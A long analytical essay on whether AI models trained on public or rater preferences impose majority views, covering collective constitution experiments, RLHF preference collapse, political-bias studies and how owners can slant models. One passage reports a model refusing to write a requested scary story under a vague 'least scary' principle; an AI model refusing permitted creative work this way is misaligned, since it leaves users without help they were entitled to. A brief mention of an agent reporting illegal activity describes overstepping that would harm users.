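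The researchers turned the best-supported statements into 75 principles. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They then trained a model on these principles using Constitutional AI, a form of preference training in which a model replaces many of the human raters by comparing answers against written principles. For comparison, they trained a second model the same way on 58 principles written by Anthropic.

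About half the ideas in the public's list and Anthropic's list overlapped. The public's list placed more emphasis on objectivity and on presenting all sides of a question. It also included requests for clear, simple answers and for flexibility toward people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list did not single out.

None of the public's principles directs the assistant to favour a party, a religion or the majority's opinion. One directs it to encourage acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another to acknowledge that a question can have more than one correct answer. Dissenters get less explicit protection. The organisers started the vote with 21 of their own statements, including one each on free speech, democracy and the needs of marginalised communities, but none of the 75 principles mentions any of these. Anthropic's own list included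 freedom of opinion, expression and assembly. The public's list, printed in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, also favours the response that "least promotes extreme beliefs". Most Americans in 1954 would have applied that phrase to Communists, and many to atheists.

Some statements failed because few people liked them, such as proposals that AI should be an ordained minister and that its training should exclude diversity, equity and inclusion. Others failed because the two opinion groups disagreed about them. One of these prioritized the common good over individual rights, and another prioritized "individual liberty over collective welfare". Neither became a principle, so the public's constitution doesn't address this old political dispute.

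The model trained on the public's principles scored as well as the other model on language and mathematics. It also showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The dimensions include religion, race and disability, so the result is mildly encouraging for minorities, though the test covers only one kind of unfairness.

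The public's principles did not change the model's political leaning. The model with the public's principles and the one with Anthropic's both gave answers closer to those of liberal Americans than to those of conservatives. The public's model resembled every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less than Anthropic's did, and Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. On questions of fact it was less evasive. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, whereas Anthropic's model said it had no view.

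### How group-informed consensus works

The researchers chose statements by group-informed consensus rather than simple majority. Polis calculates this score by multiplying together the share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement, so a group of 200 counts as much as a group of 800.

| Support among the 800 | Support among the 200 | Overall support | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
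| 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 90% | 34% | 0.18 |

A simple majority vote would rank the statement with 76 percent support above the one with 70 percent. Group-informed consensus reverses the order, because four-fifths of the smaller group do not support the more popular statement. Each group has the same weight, so the size of the 800-person group cannot make up for low support among the 200.

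Huang and colleagues set quite a high cut-off, 0.723, so that the public's list would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95. With two groups, a statement equally popular in both needed about 85 percent support in each. Even if one group agreed unanimously, the other had to reach 72 percent. Because the cut-off depended on the length of Anthropic's list, a longer list would have let in more disputed rules.

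The score protects only groups that the software detects. Suppose a religious minority makes up 1 percent of the sample, or ten people, and belongs to an opinion group of 500. If all ten reject a rule and the other 490 accept it, the group's support is 98 percent and the rule passes easily. Most of the ten might not vote on the rule at all, because nobody voted on every statement. Statements received at most 139 votes on average, so a 1 percent minority would cast one or two of them.

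The score also treats a minority's request as strictly as a majority's demand. In the table's last row, nine-tenths of the 200 want a rule and most of the 800 don't, and it scores the same 0.18. RadicalxChange's *Every statement and vote* records a real example from a small deliberation on AI and faith or culture. In one bloc, 60 percent agreed that AI talks about their faith or culture as an outsider would, but only 15 percent of the other bloc did. Many people passed, and there were only 35 votes in all. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.09, so a complaint that matters to one community would have no chance of shaping a list like Anthropic's. Group-informed consensus stops a majority from writing its preferences into the rules, but it does little for a minority that objects to existing behaviour that suits everyone else.

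### Did the procedure produce the tolerance?

The consensus filter explains part of the result, because it would have removed a principle that one side wanted to impose on the other. But most participants agreed with most of the statements they saw, so the filter had less to remove than one might expect. Before any filtering by score, the median statement scored 0.70, which corresponds to about 84 percent support in both groups.

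One reason is that participants did not see every proposal. The organisers cut the 1,127 contributed statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant proposals and statements that were hateful or too badly phrased to understand. Much of this was ordinary tidying. But a proposal that the assistant refuse to help a particular religious group would probably have counted as hateful, so participants could not have voted on it. An experiment that excludes such proposals can't measure how many people would support them.

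The organisers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that a chatbot could not do so and no written principle would change that. This was sound for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send messages could obey the statement. Of the published examples, it is the closest to the fear that AI will enforce the majority's rules. How popular it would have been is unknown.

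Abstract wording probably explains more of the agreement than either the filter or the moderation. The public's principles include being fair, being kind and having "the most good qualities", which almost nobody opposes, just as almost nobody in Prothro and Grigg's survey opposed free criticism of the majority. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, a report on online deliberations about AI, found much less agreement on a more specific question. When participants set a global agenda, 307 of 389 statements won at least 70 percent agreement, but only 2 of 51 did when a group of young people discussed how AI should vary between regions and cultures. The participants also differed, so wording and topic may not account for the whole drop.

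People can also approve a principle without foreseeing its effects. One of the 75 principles is to choose the "least scary" response. The participants who supported it may have been thinking of menacing robots, and probably did not mean to restrict horror stories. But when the researchers asked the model trained on these principles for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles wrote one.

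Other projects have also filtered for broad agreement. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that teaches participants about an issue, then finds consensus by "bridging-based ranking", which rewards agreement across groups that otherwise differ. Results from such methods show which rules a divided public can agree on, but they are poor evidence of what a majority would do if it could act alone.

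### Judging answers instead of rules

OpenAI later tried a method closer to the concrete questions in surveys of tolerance. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 chatbot requests, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. They ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

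OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the company's *Model Spec*. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Research on tolerance would predict disagreement in roughly these areas.

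The 80 percent figure has two weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so it may have interpreted the rules in a way that people like. If the figure counts pairs of replies, a model that ranked at random would match people's choices half the time.

OpenAI changed its rules in response to some of the disagreements, postponed action on others, and rejected others because of principle or feasibility. Its staff considered dangers that a person judging one reply would not, such as people using a permissive rule for mass political manipulation. They were also less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in the chain of command. The public's views therefore reached the model only if the company approved them. This weakens the assumption that a majority's wishes reach AI systems, though it leaves a great deal of power with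 the company.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published data on the reasons behind people's preferences (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). Participants scored criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write their own. The full data cover 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

For a request about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, raters gave positive scores to presenting arguments on both sides and citing evidence from real trials, and a negative score to taking a clear, one-sided stance. Another request came from a manager who said women were too emotional for leadership and asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Raters gave a positive score to stating "a clear moral objection" to discrimination and a negative score to helping the manager within the law.

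These raters wanted neutrality on a disputed economic policy but not where the user meant to wrong somebody, whereas the 2023 principle had called for it "regardless of topic". The exception protects the people who would lose jobs, so the gap between principles and cases can work in a vulnerable group's favour. The evidence for any single request is thin, however. On average only about 17 people judged each one, and when a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant scored it. People scored the criteria separately, so their scores could be inconsistent. On the hiring request, for example, they also gave a positive score to keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone.

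Because such criteria conflict, Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter version of the data with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. In the hiring case, this version dropped both the moral objection and the neutral tone. It kept a warning about the law, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women leaders and a rule against men-only advertising. Hitzig and colleagues say the shorter version often reflects their participants' dominant views.

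A request about family beliefs shows how this can affect a minority. A parent asked for help in talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what the beliefs were. One of the four surviving criteria requires the assistant to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate, morally and socially, as heterosexual ones. Another requires it to stay neutral and avoid personal opinions. A conservative religious parent would find the two hard to reconcile. One of the OpenAI models that the researchers tested gave sample wording for both affirming and traditional parents, and still met all four criteria in their scoring. A model trained strictly on the criteria might have been less accommodating.

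In a follow-up study, scores based on the criteria correctly predicted which of two replies an individual rater preferred in a little over 60 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. They matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. Averaging makes opinion look more uniform than it is, because a combined ranking hides the people who disagree with it.

### What people say without a ballot

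Voting on ready-made statements encourages agreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) instead analysed 1,500 replies from people in 75 countries who described, in their own words, how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the replies, and almost every other value in fewer than a quarter. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. People disagreed outright about safety limits on AI and about how human it should seem.

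This doesn't prove that most people reject the other values, because somebody who writes two to five sentences leaves out many things they would support if asked. The researchers describe the replies as "top of mind" preferences. Agreement between the people coding the replies was also only moderate. The replies do suggest that the majorities in voting exercises consist partly of people who merely consent to a rule. Most people will accept a rule that says "be kind", but fewer care enough to propose it. A majority of that sort is unlikely to insist on ruling permanently.

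The answers also depend on when people are asked. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) compared these general descriptions of an ideal AI with the reasons raters gave for choosing between two actual replies. The raters mostly cared about directness and correctness, while people describing an ideal AI in advance talked much more about tone, fairness and safety. Bell and colleagues' explanation is that raters seldom have reason to mention the safeguards of a model that already behaves well. A company that learned only from everyday choices could therefore underrate protections that are rarely needed but very important, including protections for minorities.

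The Collective Intelligence Project has run the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys with discussion. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that the series had held seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries by the end of 2025. These participants were not writing rules for a model, but many wanted limits on AI. Although 80.7 percent thought AI was a valuable educational tool, 73.1 percent supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to it. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* shows that, in a round on AI agents, nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable.

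These are demands for control over machines and companies, not other citizens. The Dialogues' figures on trust are less comforting, since 58 percent said they trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. A public with such views might not object much if AI systems replaced the officials who can refuse an unjust order. It might object to who built the systems, since only about 34 percent trusted AI companies. After using AI, 44.5 percent reported feeling surer of their beliefs, and 4.8 percent felt less sure. If those reports are accurate, they suggest that assistants reinforce what people already think, which would harden minority opinions as well as majority ones.

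### Masley's objection

Some critics want AI models to represent ordinary people's values more faithfully. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley says he thinks they would dislike the result. He distinguishes pluralist democracy from homogenizing democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they live, without letting any of them impose one vision on the rest. Homogenizing democracy looks for the majority's true values and makes everyone else conform to them. He gives the example of a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim voting on whether to allow a mosque, which it would probably reject.

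He argues that today's models would become "way more conservative" if the public voted on their values. More Americans have a favourable than an unfavourable view of Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, and he expects a model matching the median American would be unsure about evolution. People in much of the world hold even more conservative views.

Masley is right that the public experiments don't test his prediction that a vote would move models to the right. Nobody in 2023 voted on Davis or evolution, and statements about being truthful and relying on facts would have steered the model away from popular errors. OpenAI's finding that people departed from its rules over pseudoscience and political content fits his prediction but doesn't establish it.

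His evidence for a conservative shift on every subject is weaker. He concedes that many people may not know who Davis was or may confuse him with Thomas Jefferson. He also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who said that 30 percent of Americans want abortion to be illegal and a little over 30 percent oppose gay marriage. On those figures, a vote among Americans would give a liberal answer to both questions, and strong preference training would make the assistant give that answer almost every time. Conservatives would then be the minority who needed protection. The political leaning of a model shaped by votes would vary by issue and country, so people of any politics have a reason to distrust issue-by-issue voting.

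Group-informed consensus would settle Masley's mosque case only if the town had already chosen a default for when there is no consensus. Suppose a tenth of the Catholics and all the Muslims want to allow the mosque, while the other Catholics want to ban it. Permission scores 0.10 and a ban scores 0, so neither has consensus. The mosque can then be built if people may build whatever the town has not forbidden, but not if they need the town's approval. An AI system has a similar default, which is what it does when no public rule covers a request. In all these experiments, the developer chose that default.

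Masley would rather have communities with very different values each run their own powerful models. He doesn't mind that private products fail to represent everyone, but accepts that the question would change if AI came to determine nearly everything that happens.

### Writing the disagreement down

A consensus filter removes disputed provisions altogether, while a majority vote keeps only the winning side's version. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping both sides on record in the constitutions of publicly backed national AI models, with Denmark as its example. Each provision would be labelled settled, contested, or underdetermined, meaning deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's version beside the main one, with equal standing and a note of who supports it and why. The same committee would draft both so that the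 minority's text isn't worse written.

If one community's position appeared as the minority text in revision after revision, anyone could see that in the record and ask why. A list such as the 75 principles can't show this because it contains only what passed. Beltoft and colleagues leave open what a model should do with a contested provision. The model could describe both positions, follow the main text unless a particular setting calls for the other, or hand the decision to a person.

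They also simulated attempts to hijack the process. 1,000 citizens proposed provisions, some in bad faith, and a committee of 50 decided on them. Half the committee seats went to the model's developers and half to citizens drawn by lot. The process almost always kept at least 90 percent of the constitution free of harmful provisions until more than 55 percent of citizens were trying to insert them. Bad-faith citizens could also flood the committee with false claims of disagreement. This got much less harmful text into the constitution, but it crowded out genuine claims, including those a real minority would make.

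The developers' seats provided the safeguard against a hostile majority. When at least three-quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, mixing both tactics, the typical constitution was almost entirely harmful if developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer. If developers held three-quarters, it was almost entirely sound, but citizens had little power left. Beltoft and colleagues assumed that every developer was honest and that each provision was plainly harmful or harmless. In Derry, the people in the trusted seats belonged to the majority.

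## Do models trained on people's preferences take the majority's side?

When members of the public help write rules for AI, most ask for balance. In preference training, raters judge finished answers rather than write rules. A majority that shares a view could train an assistant to repeat it, but only if enough of its members prefer answers that agree with them to fair accounts of both sides.

### When a balanced answer wins

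Suppose 60 of 100 raters support the death penalty and 40 oppose it. They compare three answers to a question about it. Answer A argues for the death penalty, answer B argues against it, and the balanced answer gives both cases. Some raters on each side prefer the answer that argues for their view, and the rest prefer the balanced one.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
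| 35 supporters | A | Balanced | B |
| 25 supporters | Balanced | A | B |
| 15 opponents | Balanced | B | A |
| 25 opponents | B | Balanced | A |

Only 40 of the 100 raters put the balanced answer first, but it beats A by 65 to 35 and B by 75 to 25, because raters who want their own side argued would still rather read both cases than only the opposing one. Black's median voter theorem applies here, since the balanced answer lies between the other two and neither A nor B is the first choice of more than half the raters.

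If all 60 supporters put A first, A beats the balanced answer 60 to 40. But if 11 of them prefer the balanced answer, it wins the direct contest 51 to 49. Under the Borda count, which standard training approximates, three such supporters are enough, because the balanced answer's easy win over B also adds to its score.

An assistant therefore becomes partisan on an issue only if more than half its raters agree on it and also want to hear only their own side. That is most likely when the majority is large and feels strongly, as Americans did about Communists in 1954. Sometimes a one-sided answer is also what a decent person would want, as when OpenAI's raters asked for a clear moral objection to the manager who wouldn't hire women.

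### Preference collapse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual kind of preference training, can turn a narrow majority preference into the only answer users see. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It can happen even if the reward model has learned a 51–49 split perfectly, because an assistant trained only to get the highest score always gives the majority's answer.

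The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this. For two answers, the general formula that Halpern and colleagues give then reduces to a short rule:

odds after training = odds before training × (raters for ÷ raters against)^strength

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training it on a 51–49 split among raters makes it give the majority's answer about 60 percent of the time at a strength of 10 and about 98 percent at a strength of 100.

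The penalty also has a drawback. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that it preserves some of the starting model's lean in the finished one. Suppose raters prefer the balanced answer to B by 60 to 40, but the starting model gives B 80 percent of the time because it learned from a great deal of text by opponents of the death penalty. At a strength of 1, the trained model still gives B about 73 percent of the time. At 10, it gives the balanced answer about 94 percent of the time. A lightly trained model can therefore favour an answer that most of its raters ranked lower.

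Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a reward for variety, so that a fully trained model gives each answer about as often as people prefer it. When they tried a version of this on two fairly small models, the mismatch between the models' answers and the learned preferences fell by 29 and 41 percent.

On political questions, the remedy would preserve every view but give most users only one side, chosen by chance. A model that matched the first choices of the 100 raters would give 35 users in 100 an argument for the death penalty, 25 an argument against it, and 40 the balanced answer. If strong training instead makes the model settle on the balanced answer, every user reads both cases. Preference collapse is therefore a danger to minorities mainly when the model settles on a partisan answer.

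### Do people prefer balanced answers?

The split among the 100 raters is invented, but the demand for balance seems to be real. In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then collected 180,126 judgments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven.

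Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers more highly than Democrats did, and the reverse was true of Democratic-slanted answers. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that seemed to have no slant much higher in quality. If raters behave like this, balanced answers should easily beat slanted ones.

Part of this pattern may arise because people are slower to call an answer slanted when they like it. A second experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers by instructing models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Readers saw less slant in them and thought they were better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

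The models probably leaned left partly because of their starting text, for the reason Xiao and colleagues identify. Another likely cause is that companies' raters are a small group doing a different job from the survey's respondents. Bell and colleagues found that raters care mostly about directness and correctness, and an answer that takes one side can seem more direct than one that presents two.

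Companies' training may add to the lean. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave political questionnaires to 26 models. Models available only through a company's service averaged 4.54 on a scale of cultural progressivism, while models anyone can download averaged 2.58. Sakhawat and colleagues think safety training is a plausible cause, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

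### What models say when people ask

In June 2026, The Washington Post repeated much of the American study with newer models. It put the researchers' questions to six models, with personalization off and a limit of 30 words per answer (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures for each model.

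| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as built on "conservative principles", and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. Arya and Grok still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. Hall told the Post he had expected the other companies to have caught up with Gemini by then.

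The word limit probably inflated the slant, because 30 words leave little room for two arguments. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space when it discusses politics, and OpenAI could not reproduce the results. But Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers under the same limit, so the limit doesn't fully explain the slant. The coding is also crude. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and that a model could only include them by treating facts as opinions. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

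Outside the United States, models are closer to neutral. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Swedish shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media captions, and worded each request neutrally, in favour of the proposal and against it. Another model sorted the resulting 148,302 texts by the position they took.

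With neutral wording, GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50 and DeepSeek on 38. No model wrote mostly critical texts on any proposal. Part of this looks like a tendency to support whatever the request proposes. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, though few voters would support both. Even a "neutral" request could invite agreement, for example by asking for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

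The results give only weak support to the fear of majority rule. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT was almost as close to the Center Party, and Grok to the conservative Moderates. The measure also favours moderate parties. It takes the parties' positions from Swedish online voter guides, whose designers rated each position as mild (1 point from the middle) or strong (2 points). A model that stayed neutral on everything would therefore come out closest to whichever party held the most mild positions.

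*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics. His colleague Moa Johansson thinks most companies are aiming for neutral, inoffensive text. Human coders had not yet finished checking the model that sorted the texts, so small differences between models deserve little weight. A similar study in the United States placed all the models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. If the models copied each country's majority, they should look centrist in both countries. The two results fit better with models that hold roughly the same positions everywhere, a little to the left of America's centre and near Sweden's.

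Before Spain's November 2026 election, the Open University of Catalonia and Science4Insights asked six AI assistants 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (Catalan News, 2026) reports that only 10.2 percent of the 1,464 answers recommended a party outright. Grok did so in 40.6 percent of its answers and ChatGPT in 14.3 percent, while Claude and Gemini did so in less than 1 percent.

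When the assistants did recommend parties, the Socialists received 23.6 percent of the recommendations and the conservative People's Party 15.7 percent. On the left, the Socialists, Sumar and Podemos together received 47 percent. On the right, the People's Party and Vox together received 26 percent.

ChatGPT's rate had been above 43 percent in January. Raters' tastes probably didn't change that much in ten months, and Víctor Gil, who co-wrote the study, sees a "clear intention" among providers to avoid accusations of manipulation. It is unclear whether this neutrality is more than superficial.

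### How developers test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately train their models towards neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the written traits the company has used in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as either conservative or liberal. The company chose these traits, so neutral answers from Claude are only partly evidence of what raters prefer.

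Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as persuasive essays for and against the same policy, and checks whether it answers both equally well. Across 1,350 pairs, the even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Grok scored almost as well as the best model on the paired test, although Hall's respondents at about the same time thought Grok was the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results can be right, because a model may write equally good essays for either side on request and still favour one side when a user asks what the country should do. The paired test measures whether dissenters, such as the couple who want to teach at home, can get help when they insist, while the American survey measures what the assistant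 offers everyone else by default.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scored the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than their predecessors. Bias was highest on charged questions, and charged liberal questions pulled the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones.

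OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1 percent of those. The Post's figure of 80 percent for a later model is still far higher, which shows how much the result depends on the definition of bias and the length of the answer.

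Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and that AI graders often disagree with the public about what is slanted. Graders also disagree with one another. When Anthropic had GPT-5 check its results, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. A model could therefore get a good neutrality score from one grader while giving one side no useful answer.

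### Why forced choices find more slant

Many early studies gave models multiple-choice political questionnaires. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reviewed research that used the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic and a social scale, and found that most of these studies made models pick one of the listed answers. Sakhawat and colleagues used the same test in 2026 and instructed models in a way that discouraged hedging or refusing. Nearly all their models scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian.

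The example of the 100 raters shows why this method finds slant. A model trained hard on all three answers would give the balanced one almost every time. If a researcher removes that option, the choice is between A, which 60 raters prefer, and B, which 40 prefer. A model trained at a strength of 10 on that choice alone would pick A about 98 percent of the time. A forced choice therefore reveals a slant that might never appear in the same model's ordinary answers.

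Models can differ widely in which party they favor. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

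Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) supports that reply. In the last days of the campaign, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked for voting advice from their own accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers recommended a candidate outright. The two studies differed in more than the wording of the question, so the gap between them can't be attributed to forcing a choice alone. Still, people who ask ChatGPT for advice seem very unlikely to get Democratic recommendations anywhere near 97 percent of the time.

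Forced-choice scores are also unstable. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording the prompt or giving a model more training could shift its score significantly, and that training on politically neutral text shifted it as much as training on political text. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models' scores were very steady when they repeated the same test, so the instability comes more from the method than from random variation. They also found that the Political Compass's social scale, which is meant to measure support for authority, mainly tracked cultural traditionalism. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) therefore took its questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, and measured the positions that models took in open-ended text.

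Open answers better reflect what chatbot users read, but forced choices are realistic for some other uses. An AI system that sorts job applications or decides on permits for the education ministry has to accept or reject each one, so a slant that hedging conceals in a chatbot could decide the case.

### A lean that most people don't share

In the Post's test, the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which, according to Gallup, most Americans have supported for decades. In Convovo's results, GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Neither national opinion on the death penalty nor local opinion in those districts explains these answers.

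This counts against the third assumption in the default version of the fear, that the majority's will reaches the assistants people use. Preference training hasn't made them reflect national opinion. They mostly hedge, and when they lean, the lean seems to come largely from their training text and their developers' choices. That lean may still match the majority's view on a particular question, and the Post did not check how popular each answer was. The same answer about the death penalty would be the majority's in a country where most people oppose capital punishment.

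One fear is that a few people will set the default for everyone, including the majority. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that the data behind AI models tends to reflect the values of rich, educated, Western democracies. The default can also reflect one person's views. Grok leaned left on many topics in the Post's test, but on trans rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's public view. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody at the company intervened. People who disagree with an assistant's slant may not notice it, whereas a persistent minority can at least see from the vote count that it lost.

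A balanced default would address both fears better, though its effects wouldn't be neutral. Hall warns that it can reinforce the status quo, and Schaul reports a view among scholars that middle positions tend to help the stronger side. If the law already allows executions, an answer that gives both cases and recommends nothing does little to change it. But whenever one of the 60 supporters asks, they also see the opponents' case. Mill thought the majority's need to hear such arguments was a strong reason to give minorities seats in parliament.

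The majority may still influence AI systems through government instead of through raters. President Trump has signed an order saying AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". According to Schaul, some Democrats fear the order will make the models tilt to the right.

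## How easily can a model's neutrality be changed?

During 2026, ChatGPT became much less willing to recommend a Spanish political party. If OpenAI caused that change, it could also reverse it. Neutral assistants are a good argument against the fear of permanent majority rule only if they stay neutral when the people who control them want otherwise.

### What training leaves inside a model

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined whether training removes a model's partisan leanings or only keeps them out of its answers. She compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. Meta trained the base version only to predict text, then trained the Instruct version further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

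Language models represent text as long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to those numbers to predict something about the text, in this case the writer's party. Tam fit the probe using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. It gives positive scores to text that resembles Republican tweets and negative scores to text that resembles Democratic ones. When it scores one tweet from each party, the Republican tweet gets the higher score more than 93 percent of the time.

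Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The best way to cook a steak is...". The base version's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.235. The trained version's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The base version's completions included claims that abortion access is "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All is "a disaster for the American people". The trained version generated a summary of the arguments about abortion and a neutral description of the health policy.

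She then used a second tool to break the internal numbers into thousands of separate features, and picked out five that matched recognisable partisan themes, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features were active on some prompts in the base version but on none of the 84 in the trained version. When she turned up the anti-Biden feature, the base version called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the trained version kept describing their aims. She concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to what the model writes. That connection can be restored, though. In earlier work on the trained version, pushing the numbers along the whole partisan direction made the model reverse its positions and invent political authorities.

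The study covers one small model from 2024. Outsiders can't run the same tests on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their companies don't release the models' internal numbers. Tam fitted the probe only to the trained version. The base version organises its numbers differently, so the probe's scores for it may not measure partisanship, and part of the drop in spread may come from that mismatch. The finding that partisan structure survives training is more reliable, because the probe detected that structure directly in the trained version. It is also less worrying than it sounds, because a model needs to tell the parties' rhetoric apart to summarise an election well.

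In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) found that further training can undo the same Llama model's neutrality. They trained it on articles written from a progressive or conservative point of view in response to 3,240 pairs of prompts. Its score on Anthropic's paired test of even-handedness fell from 82 percent to about 50 percent. When they labelled each article's slant during training and then ran the model with an "unbiased" label, it scored 65 percent. These figures are rough, because one Claude model wrote the articles and another graded the results. Still, a government ministry could easily produce a few thousand such examples.

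### What owners can do

An owner can slant a model without retraining it by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. xAI did this to Grok in 2025, according to a New York Times analysis described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. Under the May prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". By 6 July xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

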